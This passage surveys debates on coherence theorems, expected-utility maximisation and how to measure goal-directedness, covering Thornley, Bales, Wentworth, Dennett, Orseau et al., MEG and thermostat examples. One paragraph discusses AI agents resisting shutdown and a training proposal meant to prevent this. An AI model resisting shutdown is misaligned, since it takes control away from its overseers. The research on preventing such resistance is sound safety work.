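Shah accepted that the move from weak to strong goals makes sense, though it is unclear how strong the pressure is. Shah objected to the step from intelligence to weak goals, because the theorems assume that the agent cares about something and so can't show that it does. For instance, Shah questioned whether the language model GPT-3 cared about anything. Most people probably expect a superintelligent system to care about things, and on balance Shah agreed, but whether it does depends on how people build it.

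So they disagreed less than their titles suggest. A commenter pointed out that "imply" often means "make likely" in ordinary speech, and proposed "entail" for Shah's title, which now uses it.

### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that, contrary to claims made in AI safety, no theorem shows that an agent risks pursuing dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's don't mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that certain agents will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain only the agent's beliefs. Constraints on its preferences would have to come from money-pump arguments, which rely on assumptions that may be false of AI.

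Thornley concentrates on the completeness axiom and distinguishes indifference from having no preference either way. An agent can lack a preference in this sense even though it always has to choose something. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar. By contrast, someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and still have none if we add a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and completeness rules it out.

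An agent with such a gap might swap the egg and the dollar for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but together they leave it a dollar poorer. It can avoid this loss by never choosing an option that it prefers less than one it turned down earlier. Once it has given up the egg and the dollar, it will refuse to swap the album for the egg alone.

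Thornley argues that this policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must choose between B and C, and that B is worse than A, so the policy requires C. If C were worse than B, then by transitivity it would also be worse than A. The agent would have foreseen that both options were worse than A, and would have kept A. So C isn't worse than B, and the agent can choose it without going against any preference.

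Gustafsson replied to Thornley that an agent holding the album has no reason to care what it could have had earlier, since the egg alone isn't worse than anything now on offer. Thornley was willing to concede this point about reasons, because the question was what advanced AI will do, and an AI that followed the policy would avoid the loss. The policy does make choices depend on history, so two agents that hold the album and get the same offer may respond differently if they have turned down different things. Anyone who thinks an agent's choices should depend only on what lies ahead must reject the policy.

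Gaps in an agent's preferences may even be useful. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* describes training agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length. Given some further conditions, such an agent would never give anything up to make a longer or shorter history more likely, and so wouldn't resist shutdown. It could still prefer to get more done in any given length of time.

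### How much pressure there would be

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales divides the argument about AI into three claims: that money pumps support all four axioms, that advanced AI will be immune to money pumps, and that it is useful to know that an AI behaves as if it maximised expected utility. Bales rejects all three as they stand.

Nobody has found a money pump that exploits agents for violating continuity. The closest argument involves an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some outcome, and will still pay a penny however small the risk becomes. The agent isn't guaranteed to lose overall, though its behaviour may look foolish. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness works if the aim is only to model what an AI does, whereas Thornley is concerned with how the AI actually decides.

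Bales doubts that AI will be fully immune partly because successful organisations aren't. Suppose a company board decides by majority vote, and its members rank three plans as follows.

- Alice: Z, X, Y
- Bob: X, Y, Z
- Carol: Y, Z, X

Each of the three directors' rankings is consistent, but the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Many companies still decide by majority vote despite fierce competition, so presumably the inconsistency does them little harm or voting has other advantages.

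Immunity to money pumps also has limited benefits. A money pump works only if someone knows the agent's preferences and can offer the right trades. Most swindlers use simpler methods, such as lying, which also work on consistent victims. Checking every option for consistency takes a lot of computation, which might be more useful for something else, such as understanding the stock market. An AI with circular preferences may not even want to build a consistent successor. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a successor that prefers A to C will pay to swap C for A, even though its maker prefers C.

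Bales agrees with Shah that we can infer nothing about behaviour from the conclusion unless we limit the utility functions, for example to fairly simple ones because they are easier to compute. But then the argument has to start from knowledge about the AI, and it had seemed attractive because it needed so little of that knowledge.

Bales still thinks these considerations will probably push AI some way towards behaving like an expected-utility maximiser, especially in situations that it meets often or that carry a serious risk of exploitation. Grace holds a similar view.

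### Consistency across time

Once we stipulate that only final outcomes count, consistency is a real constraint. John Wentworth's *Coherence of Caches and Agents* explains why with a small game. A player has a whole number between 0 and 99 and ten turns to change it. On each turn the player can do one of four things:

- double the number if it is divisible by 5, and otherwise leave it alone
- add 2
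- subtract 1
- halve the number if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add 1

A move that would take the number out of range does nothing. Each number has a utility, but only the utility of the final number counts.

A program can play this well by storing, for each number at each time, the best final utility it can still reach. Programmers call such a store a cache. From 23 the four moves lead to 23, 25, 22 and 70, so the stored values must satisfy

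value(23, time 5) = the largest of value(23, time 6), value(25, time 6), value(22, time 6) and value(70, time 6)

This is the Bellman equation again, with utility only at the end. If those four values are 12, 31, 8 and 20, the entry for 23 at time 5 has to be 31, so an entry of 40 is an error. We can see this without knowing the program's final utilities, because the equation is the same whatever they are.

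A system whose stored values break the equation can still maximise a utility function over final outcomes, so Wentworth's inference that it doesn't is slightly too strong. For example, doubling every value for time 6 would break the equation without changing any move, because the program only compares values for the same time.

Wentworth's test on choices avoids this problem. Suppose a system with one turn left can keep what it has, but always swaps a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza, and a pizza for a cookie. It can't value a final carrot more than a final cookie, a pizza more than a carrot, and a cookie more than a pizza, so its choices are consistent only if it values all three equally and breaks ties this way. If there are enough such cycles, every final outcome must have the same value, and the system isn't pursuing any of them.

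We need to know the policy to see this, because the three choices start from different places at the same moment and no single run of the game could include them all. We also need to ignore any memory of how the system got its carrot. Otherwise it never reaches the same state twice, which is the problem Ngo raised. The constraint also disappears if each step can have its own utility, since Wentworth shows how to work backwards from any stored values to step-by-step utilities that justify them. One reader added that many agents fall in between, such as a man who wants to get out of debt eventually and to act honourably along the way.

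### Health points

Wentworth's program stores its values in a table, but it is much less clear what a utility would be in a person or in most AI systems. Commenting on Grace's post, Ngo objected that Grace relies on preferences inside the agent without saying what they are. The closest Grace comes to a definition is that a preference tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, which again describes behaviour.

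Ngo compared utility to the health points of characters in games, who die when their points reach zero. One could prove theorems about health points in some class of games, for example that having more is always good. Real people also die if they suffer enough damage, so health points are clearly related to health. But nobody knows what it would mean for a real person to have a certain number of health points, and using the term in medicine would only make our knowledge seem more precise than it is.

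Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, liked the analogy but drew a different lesson from it. He considered a hypothetical proof that the best way to decide which patients to treat first involves giving each person a number of points, such that people very probably die at zero and a bullet in the thigh takes about five points from anyone. In his view, this would be a great advance in understanding health and risk, even if the proof relied on an idea of damage that others still had to explain.

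Ngo agreed that a system of health points would be valuable if it helped doctors set priorities, which is much how economists use utilities. But it wouldn't help anyone design an artificial liver, because for that you need to know about cells, tissues and metabolic pathways. Trying to build the liver with the most health points would distract you from them. Ngo thought people make a similar mistake when they reason about how to design advanced AI in terms of utilities, because understanding an agent's goals requires an account of its concepts, instincts and desires, and of what each does in its thinking.

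## When a goal predicts better than a mechanism

Every policy fits some utility function, but few of those functions are useful for prediction. On the predictive reading, a system is a maximiser only to the degree that a description of its goals and beliefs predicts its behaviour better than a mechanical description does, or equally well in far fewer words.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting things the intentional stance. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) explains that we decide to treat a thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and then expect it to do whatever would serve those wants if those beliefs were true. He holds that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict this way, over a wide range, really does have beliefs, because being predictable this way is all it takes to have them.

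### The chess computer, the stone and the lectern

Dennett's original example, in *Intentional Systems* (1971), was a chess computer, whose opponent can try to predict its moves in three ways.

- From the physical stance, the opponent traces the electrical signals through the circuits until a move comes out. This would work in principle but is hopeless in practice.
- From the design stance, the opponent assumes that the machine is in working order and follows the instructions in its program.
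- From the intentional stance, the opponent works out the best move, given the rules, the aim of winning and the information the computer has, and expects the computer to play it.

By 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, which left only the intentional stance. The intentional stance often fails to pick out a single move, but it still narrows the choice a great deal, because usually only half a dozen or so of the legal moves have any merit. The stances are compatible, since one person can use the intentional stance to play against the computer, the design stance to improve its program and the physical stance to repair it.

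Dennett was willing to take the intentional stance towards clams, apple trees and even lightning, which an electrician had told him "always wants to find the best way to ground". But the definition excludes a lectern, even though it behaves exactly like a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. Dennett argues that we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose the beliefs and desires to match, so they don't help us predict what it will do. The definition excludes the twitching robot for the same reason.

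*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses two more of Dennett's examples. Someone who says that a falling stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why its path is a parabola, whereas Newton's laws predict the parabola directly. The thermostat is a borderline case because the rule "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple and predict much the same behaviour.

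Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes that a goal is worth mentioning when it unites behaviour that no single mechanism unites. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many sensations, and these cases probably share no physiological feature that its other behaviour lacks. The condition would rule out the thermostat, because one switch accounts for all the behaviour that its goal explains.

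### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues calculate whether a system is better described as a device or as an agent. They describe a device by a rule that gives a probability for each possible next output, based on everything the device has received and done so far. They describe an agent by a utility function and an environment in which one can work out which actions serve that function best. Any system can be described in both ways, so they calculate which kind of description gave the higher probability to what the system did.

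1. Take a set of possible devices and give each a prior weight. Average the probabilities that they assign to the observed behaviour, using those weights. Call the result M_d.
2. Do the same for a set of possible agents, one for each candidate goal. Call the result M_g.
3. Before seeing any behaviour, treat "agent" and "device" as equally likely.
4. Apply Bayes' rule. Since the two priors are equal, they cancel, which leaves

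P(agent given the behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

The agents can make mistakes. At each step, an agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. Nobody knows ε in advance, so the calculation averages over all values from 0 to 1.

The averages penalise flexibility, because a set of descriptions that could fit almost any behaviour must spread its probability across all those behaviours and so assigns little to the one that occurred.

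### Ten steps along a corridor

In the experiments, the system is a triangle that can move up, down, left or right on a grid with walls. The grid also contains four balloons, coloured red, green, blue and magenta, and each candidate goal is to reach a different one. A device responds only to its last action and what is in the cell ahead.

Suppose the triangle takes ten steps to the right along an empty corridor that leads to the red balloon. At every step, moving right is the only best action for reaching red, and it is not the best action for reaching any other balloon. The triangle was already moving right when we started watching, so its context is the same at every step.

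If the goal is red, the probability of ten best actions in a row is the average of (1 − ε)^10 over all values of ε, which is 1/11. Each goal has a weight of 1/4, so red contributes 1/44. The other goals add almost nothing, because under them the triangle would have made ten mistakes in a row. So M_g is about 1/44, or 0.0227.

The device calculation starts with every way of dividing the probability among the four actions equally likely. The probability of ten moves to the right in one context is then

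M_d = 3! × 10! / 13! = 6/1716 = 0.0035

and the probability that the triangle is an agent is 0.0227 / (0.0227 + 0.0035), or about 0.87.

We can see where the difference comes from by comparing the predictions move by move. The device description gives the successive moves to the right probabilities of 1/4, 2/5, 3/6 and so on up to 10/13. The agent description starts with a factor of 1/4 for the choice of goal, but then gives the moves probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 10/11.

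The gap widens if the corridor has a corner. Suppose the triangle takes five steps right, meets a wall, and takes five steps up, again always following the best route to red. M_g is still about 1/44. But the device description now requires learning the triangle's response separately in three contexts, so M_d falls to 1/56 × 1/4 × 1/35, or 1/7840. The probability of "agent" rises to 0.994. The agent description does better because a single goal covers all three contexts.

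### What the triangle did

Orseau and colleagues tried the test on several longer paths.

| Path | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | about 4 in a billion |
| Follows the walls, turning whenever one is ahead | practically 0 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 0.999 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 were enough | 0.99999 |
| Heads for one balloon, then turns towards another | practically 1 |
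| Moves at random for 100 steps | 0.08 |

The roundabout trip to the blue balloon scores highly because the balloon is hard to reach, which outweighs the wasted steps. An agent with one fixed goal predicted the path that changes target worse than a device did, so Orseau and colleagues also allowed agents that switch goals, with a probability of switching that falls over time.

A simple rule about when to turn predicts the wall-following triangle's path very well. The experiment never compared this rule with the goal of avoiding walls, which was not among the four candidates.

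The random path shows a limit of comparing only two descriptions. The test result is 0.92 to 0.08 in favour of "device", but both descriptions predicted the path slightly worse than a fixed probability of 1/4 for each of the four moves would have.

For systems in general, Orseau and colleagues suggest including every device that a computer program could describe, and halving a device's weight for each extra bit in its program. But one such program is a general planner that takes a goal and works out the best action. An agent can therefore be described as a device by adding this planner to its goal. The planner's length is fixed, so the agent description's advantage over the device description can never exceed a fixed amount, however long we watch.

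Orseau and colleagues therefore consider also penalising devices for computing time, since planning takes a lot of it. But the agent description isn't penalised for planning, so everything may now look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest penalising long utility functions more heavily. A program that plans is also a mechanism, so the comparison between goals and mechanisms depends on how much we penalise each description for planning.

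### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score that varies by degrees, called maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG. To find the MEG of a policy π for a utility function U:

1. For each level of expected utility that some policy could achieve, find the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. These policies model an agent pursuing U at every level of competence, without assuming anything else about it.
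2. From these, choose the policy π′ that best predicts what π does.
3. Take the logarithm of the probability that π′ gives to each of π's decisions, and average over the situations π gets into.
4. Subtract what one would score by guessing at random.

As a formula,

MEG = max over π′ of E[ sum over decisions of ( log π′(decision given what the system observes) − log(1/n) ) ]

where E is the average when the system follows π, and n is the number of options at each decision.

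For example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and then goes one way or the other. It gets 1 for reaching the cheese and −1 for missing it. The policies in step 1 are to head for the cheese with probability p, for every p from 0 to 1. If the mouse actually heads for the cheese 80% of the time, the best predictor has p = 0.8, and its average score, in natural logarithms, is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing scores log 0.5 = −0.69, so the MEG is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

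| Chance of heading for the cheese | Score of best predictor | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as highly for getting cheese as one that always finds it, because step 1 covers every achievable level of utility, including those below what chance would give. Similarly, the thermostat with reversed wiring scores as highly for keeping the room at 20 degrees as the ordinary one. MacDermott and colleagues defend this on the grounds that MEG measures how unlikely a result is to be an accident, and a mouse is no more likely to miss the cheese every time by accident than to find it every time. Putting a minus sign in front of the score whenever the policy does worse than chance would distinguish the two kinds of behaviour.

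A system always scores 0 for anything it can't affect. Multiplying a utility function by a nonzero constant, or adding a constant to it, leaves the score unchanged, as it should if the scale and zero point are conventions. The highest possible score grows with the number of decisions and options, because a longer task offers more evidence.

If we don't know what a system might be pursuing, we can take its highest score over a class of utility functions, such as all functions of where the mouse ends up. This is only informative if the class excludes functions of the system's own actions. Otherwise, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score, for the same reason that Shah could find a utility function for any policy. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces.

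They also proved that we needn't look far into the future for evidence. If a system can affect next week only through tomorrow's state, then its highest score over all utility functions of tomorrow's state is at least as high as its highest score over all utility functions of next week's state.

### Cliffs and easy goals

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row and the wind sometimes blows the agent towards it. The agent gains 10 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for each cliff square, and loses 1 for every other square.

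In one experiment, otherwise optimal policies took a growing share of their actions at random. MEG for the real reward fell from 2.4 when a tenth of the actions were random to 0.2 when half were, and then almost to 0. A neural network was also trained to search for the utility function over states with the highest MEG. Its scores started much higher, at 26.1, but fell to 0.09 when nine tenths of the actions were random.

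One likely reason for the gap between 2.4 and 26.1 is that the policies in step 1 make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, while a policy with random actions mixed in steps towards a cliff as readily as anywhere else. A measure of goal-directedness therefore has to assume something about how imperfect agents go wrong. Orseau and colleagues assume instead that agents choose among wrong actions at random.

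The other experiment made the goal easier by enlarging it from one square to four. The optimal policy's score for the real reward fell from 37.8 with one goal square to 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. Doing well is weaker evidence of a goal when many policies would do well. The neural network's scores stayed between 32 and 35 because the optimal policy always headed for the nearest goal squares. It therefore looked like the policy of an agent that wanted only those squares.

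MEG compares how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour with how well random guessing does, whereas the test of Orseau and colleagues compares the goal with a mechanism. A thermostat can therefore get the highest possible MEG even though its switching rule predicts its behaviour just as well. MEG also depends on which situations a system encounters. Two policies that differ only in their first move may lead to different situations and get very different scores.

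Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, measure goal-directedness without choosing a particular goal. They draw reward functions at random, find a near-optimal policy for each, and ask how much more likely this process is to produce a given policy than drawing policies at random would be. In small artificial worlds with ten states, the most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state, which reward-maximising policies did less often.

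### An interpretation for every system

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, examine how much the stance can rule out. In their framework, an observer knows exactly how a system would respond to any series of inputs, and interprets the system as if it inhabited an imagined environment that sometimes sends a success signal. This environment represents both the system's beliefs and its goal. The interpretation is permissible if no other policy would make at least one success more likely in that environment.

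They prove that every system has such an interpretation, though it may be trivial. For example, if success doesn't depend on what the system does, every policy is optimal. They also prove that a system has a better interpretation, in which its policy is the only optimal one, if and only if it is deterministic. For a deterministic system, we can imagine an environment in which any departure from its actual policy makes success impossible, much like the repaired version of Shah's utility function. A random policy can't be the only optimal one, because it is a mixture of deterministic policies that would do just as well.

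The framework also shows how hard it is to separate beliefs from goals. Suppose the system has made one move and can't tell whether it succeeded. There is a 90% chance that it did, in which case action A would bring a second success. If it failed, it needs action B to succeed. A system that wants at least one success should choose B, because its choice matters only if the first move failed. An observer who ignored the earlier chance of success might conclude that the system was certain it had failed, although it had probably succeeded.

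McGregor and colleagues regard their result as a challenge to anyone who hopes, like Orseau and colleagues, to detect agents from their behaviour, because being optimal for some goal doesn't distinguish agents from anything else. But the test in *Agents and Devices* measures how well goals predict behaviour, with a penalty for complicated goals. A description of an environment that punishes every departure from a policy has to include the whole policy, so it is no shorter than a description of the policy itself. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't yet rank interpretations, and doubt that a belief in such an environment would ever be a useful explanation of what a real agent does.

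### Whether there is a fact of the matter

The result depends on the observer's starting assumptions. In the straight corridor, the probability of "agent" was 0.87. It drops to about 0.39 if the observer considers forty candidate goals instead of four, or if the observer keeps the four goals but starts out thinking devices are ten times as likely as agents. If all four balloons were behind the triangle, the probability would be about 0.0004.

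Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. In one of their cases, a mouse in a grid without cheese has an MEG of 0 for getting cheese whether it searches hard or wanders at random, because nothing it does affects whether it gets any. MEG therefore does not distinguish having a goal from being able to achieve it. MacDermott and colleagues can reply that they treat MEG as a measure of evidence, so 0 means no evidence of a goal rather than evidence that there is none. Putting cheese in the grid would soon show whether the mouse wanted it.

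The exact goal is harder to identify. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Each of these goals predicts the same run. Further experiments could separate some of them, but some finer distinctions will always remain untested. Rajcic and Søgaard add that when two mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on the other's, and the calculations soon become impractical.

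Looking inside the system doesn't obviously help, since different systems could pursue the same goal by different internal means. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier given the networks' weights couldn't tell which task each had learned. This is only weak evidence against Xu and Rivera, who had some success telling language models apart by how they were trained. Their classifier used the models' internal activity rather than their weights, and it still worked on models trained on different data.

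Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a system fits the model used to measure it, not a property of the system alone. They still think such scores can be useful if researchers are open about the assumptions.

In 1971 Dennett wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone's strategies for predicting it. By 1981, however, he wanted to discourage the idea that whether something has beliefs depends on the observer. He argued that we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works if we do is an objective fact.

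Daniel Dennett imagines a Martian who can predict human affairs by calculating the movement of every particle. Mrs Gardner answers the telephone, says that her caller is bringing the boss home within the hour, and asks the caller to pick up some wine. A human who overhears her can predict that a car will arrive with two people in it, one of them carrying a bottle. To predict the same thing, the Martian has to calculate every turn and every touch of the brakes. If the Martian knows nothing of beliefs and desires, the human's success will look like magic, because the Martian has missed a real pattern.

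Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, makes this idea more precise with rows of printed dots. Ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, except for random errors. Listing all 900 dots takes 900 bits. If there are few errors, describing the alternation and listing the exceptions takes far fewer bits. With enough errors, it takes just as many. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, even if nobody ever finds that description. By this standard, goals are a real pattern in a system's behaviour if stating them and the exceptions takes fewer bits than listing the behaviour.

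This answers the objection that goals exist only in the observer's mind, but it doesn't show that a system has exactly one set of them. Several patterns can exist in the same data. Dennett accepts that two accounts of someone's beliefs might predict equally well, with no further fact to decide between them. He expects this to be rare for people, because rival interpretations become harder to find as a system becomes more complex. For example, a thermostat's control unit could just as well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. If it could also detect people shivering, infer that Winnipeg is cold in December and buy the cheapest fuel, it could hardly be doing anything but heating a room.

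*Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stricter test, under which a system really has a pattern if a short program can compute the interpretation from the physical facts. The program's length depends on the programming language, which someone still has to choose, so the test reduces the observer's role but doesn't remove it.

### Playing go without looking ahead

Neither the test of Orseau and colleagues nor MEG requires a system to forecast anything. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game go, chose its moves by searching through possible continuations using neural networks. One of these, the policy network, proposes moves directly from a position and plays at a high level even without the search. Orseau and colleagues point out that a mechanical description of this network would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas the description "it wants to win at the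 game of go" is very short.

This example is informal and the calculation was not run, but the network seems a clear case of a system that the intentional stance helps predict even though it only reacts to the board. Someone who thinks a maximiser must search would not count the network as one. How much the goal helps also depends on who is predicting. A strong player can use it to predict many of the network's moves, while a beginner can predict little more than who will win.

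## Thermostats and other feedback controllers

A thermostat is simple enough that we can trace everything it does, unlike AlphaGo's policy network, which is too large for anyone to follow from input to output. We can then ask what would have to be true for the thermostat to have a goal, a belief or a model of the room.

### Two ways to heat a room

A traditional thermostat contains a strip of two metals, such as brass and steel, bonded face to face. Brass expands more than steel as it warms, so the strip bends when the temperature changes.

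1. The room cools, and the strip bends towards an electrical contact.
2. The strip touches the contact, which closes a circuit and starts the heater.
3. The room warms, and the strip bends back.
4. The strip leaves the contact, which breaks the circuit and stops the heater.

Turning the dial changes the temperature at which the strip meets the contact. Most thermostats turn the heater on at a slightly lower temperature than they turn it off at, so that it doesn't switch on and off rapidly.

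The shape of the strip depends on how warm the room is now, and no part of the device depends on how warm the room will be in an hour or would be if the heater stayed off. The thermostat doesn't compare heating with not heating, because the shape of the strip already determines whether the heater runs.

A controller can also plan. Suppose a room gains 2 °C in each hour of heating and loses 1 °C in each hour without it. Heating costs 10 pence an hour for the first two hours and 30 pence an hour for the next two. The room starts at 19 °C and must be between 19 and 25 °C at the end of every hour. The controller simulates all 16 ways of switching the heater on or off over the four hours, finds that six of them meet the limits, and picks the cheapest of those six.

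| Schedule | Temperature after each hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| on, on, off, off | 21, 23, 22, 21 | 20p |
| on, off, off, on | 21, 20, 19, 21 | 40p |
| on, off, on, off | 21, 20, 22, 21 | 40p |
| on, on, off, on | 21, 23, 22, 24 | 50p |
| on, on, on, off | 21, 23, 25, 24 | 50p |
| on, off, on, on | 21, 20, 22, 24 | 70p |

A thermostat that checks the room once an hour, starts the heater at 19 and stops it at 21 would follow the second schedule. Heating would cost twice as much to reach the same final temperature, because the thermostat can't heat the room early to avoid the higher price. Engineers call the planning method model predictive control. A controller that uses it usually carries out only the first step of its schedule, then measures the room and plans again.

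A controller can act early without forecasting anything. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) gives the example of a cow. A centre in its brain makes the body produce more heat, but only after the blood has cooled. If ice-cold air blows past the cow, nerves in its skin detect the cold, and the blood warms up without cooling first. A heating system with an outdoor sensor can also act early by following a fixed rule to heat more when it is colder outside.

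### Purpose and belief

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow made the best-known case for crediting such devices with goals. They called behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed towards some final condition, and thought that all such behaviour requires negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal controls what the system does next. A target-seeking torpedo has a purpose in this sense. A clock was designed for a purpose but has none of its own, because its hands aren't moving towards any final condition.

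By this definition a thermostat has a purpose too. Rosenblueth and colleagues divided feedback into predictive and non-predictive kinds, so foresight isn't necessary. A cat chasing a mouse predicts, because it runs towards where the mouse will be. An amoeba only follows whatever it is reacting to, and the thermostat resembles the amoeba. Even the cat, as they describe it, only extrapolates one path and doesn't compare several courses of action. According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, their paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's unsuccessful wartime attempt to build a machine that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

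In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy attributes to a thermostat three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. The philosopher John Searle, quoted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), called this his favourite exaggerated claim on behalf of the computer.

McCarthy's claim was more modest than Searle made it sound. He agreed that we can understand a thermostat without ascribing beliefs to it, and admitted that he was partly trying to provoke people. He thought it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us predict or repair the machine. When the upstairs of his own house got too hot, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there,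 or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. Neither did; a stuck valve had kept the downstairs controller from shutting off the flow of hot water. McCarthy also noted that thermostats that measure temperature in quite different ways can have the same belief structure.

McGregor and colleagues describe a long disagreement over whether simple feedback systems such as thermostats are agents. Wooldridge and Jennings count them as agents, as do Russell and Norvig in their AI textbook. The philosophers Fred Dretske and Hans Jonas hold that a thermostat only behaves in some ways as if it were an agent. McGregor and colleagues leave the question open, because a theory of what it means to behave like an agent is useful whichever side is right.

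For expected utility, which beliefs McCarthy ascribes to the thermostat matters more than whether they are really beliefs. He ascribes the belief that it is too cold, but none about whether the heating is on or what would happen if it were. An agent that chooses by comparing outcomes needs beliefs about what would happen if it acted. So we can accept everything McCarthy ascribes to the thermostat and still deny that it is a maximiser on the process reading.

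### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby's paper "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System" seems to let us infer a model from successful regulation alone. If the title were true, a working thermostat would have to be a model of the room, whether or not we could find one by looking inside. Conant and Ashby concluded that their theorem made model-building compulsory for designers of regulators, and that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment.

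The theorem involves three things: the state of the system S, the regulator's action R, and an outcome Z that depends on both. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as small as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are:

H(Z) = − sum over outcomes z of p(z) × log p(z)

It is 0 when the outcome is always the same. Suppose mild and cold days are equally common and the room ends up at these temperatures.

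| Weather | Heater off | Heater on |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20° | 24° |
| Cold | 16° | 20° |

A regulator that heats only on cold days keeps the room at 20 degrees every day, so the entropy is 0. What Conant and Ashby proved is that the simplest optimal regulator always takes the same action in the same state. The proof goes like this:

1. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state, and that the two lead to different outcomes.
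2. It could shift a little probability towards whichever of these outcomes is more common overall. That would make the outcomes less evenly spread and so lower the entropy.
3. But the entropy was already as low as possible, so this can't happen. All the actions that an optimal regulator takes in a given state must lead to the same outcome.
4. It can therefore pick one of these actions and always take it, without making the entropy any higher.

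The "model" is just the resulting rule from states to actions, which in the example is "off when mild, on when cold". This is much less than the title suggests. If the walls were so thick that the weather made no difference, the simplest optimal regulator would leave the heater off all year, and that rule would still count as a model of the weather.

The theorem also doesn't cover every good regulator. If the house had two identical heaters, a regulator that tossed a coin each cold day to choose between them would do just as well, although its action wouldn't be a function of the weather. Conant and Ashby acknowledged such regulators and called them unnecessarily complex. Their measure of success, low entropy, is also odd, since a room that is always at 5 degrees has lower entropy than one that varies between 20 and 21.

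Another reason ordinary thermostats fit the good regulator theorem badly is that most measure the room temperature, so they respond only after the room has begun to cool. Conant and Ashby called this error-controlled regulation and considered it primitive, because it can never remove all the variation. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* instead illustrates the theorem with a thermostat that measures fluctuations in the outside temperature.

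John Wentworth argues in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that the 1970 claim is false if making a model has its usual meaning of reconstructing a system's variables from some information about them. The 1970 paper has over 1,700 citations, and *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (2025) still relies on its claim in a discussion of world models for AI.

### Stronger theorems

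One way to repair the Good Regulator Theorem is to make the regulator's task harder. Wentworth shows that an information bottleneck can force the simplest optimal regulator to build a real internal model. The regulator has to compress its observations before it learns what it will need them for, so it must keep whatever could matter later. A thermostat has one task and can act on each reading at once, so it never faces this constraint. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* keeps the original aim of minimising entropy but lets the regulator have imperfect knowledge of its environment.

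Control theory has a more precise result, the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham published in 1976. For linear systems, a controller that perfectly cancels a certain kind of disturbance, and keeps doing so when details of the system change, must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance.

Suppose a room steadily loses 2 kilowatts of heat. A simple controller supplies 1 kilowatt for every degree that the room is below 20, so the room settles at 18 degrees, where the heating balances the loss. A better controller also keeps a running total of the error and adds heat in proportion to that total. The total grows until the room is at exactly 20 degrees, and by then the heat added this way makes up the full 2 kilowatts. The total then stays constant, as the heat loss does, and this is the copy that the principle requires.

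This "internal model" is a single stored number. The controller uses it to set how much heat to supply now, but not to predict the room's temperature under a different heating schedule. An on-off thermostat doesn't need even this number, because it lets the temperature drift up and down and so never regulates it perfectly.

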